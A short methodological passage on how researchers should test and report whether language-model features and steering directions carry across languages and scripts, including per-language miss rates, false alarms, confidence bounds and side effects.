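A researcher who calls a feature shared should list the languages and scripts in which they tested it, because a feature that works in English, Spanish and German may fail in Bengali or Serbian Cyrillic. The test should include text originally written in each language, since translations from English may stay closer to English than ordinary text does. It should also include romanised text wherever users are likely to type it.

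For each language and script, the report should give the miss rate at a threshold fixed in advance on the original language, because an average over languages can hide a complete failure in one of them. It also needs the miss rate for paraphrases in the original language as a comparison, since Karne's features missed reworded English up to 15% of the time. It should include false alarms as well, because a feature that fires on everything never misses. If a feature misses none of $n$ independent examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95% confidence level, so a feature that detects all 30 Swahili threats in a test might still miss one in ten Swahili threats overall.

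When a steering direction found in one language is used in another, the report should compare its effect with that of a direction found in the second language and a random direction of the same size. It should also measure side effects, including whether the output stays in the right language, whether it keeps the same content, and how well the model does on unrelated tasks. These measurements have to cover every language in which people will use the model, not only those the researcher meant to steer, because removing a "French" feature can also damage the model's Spanish.
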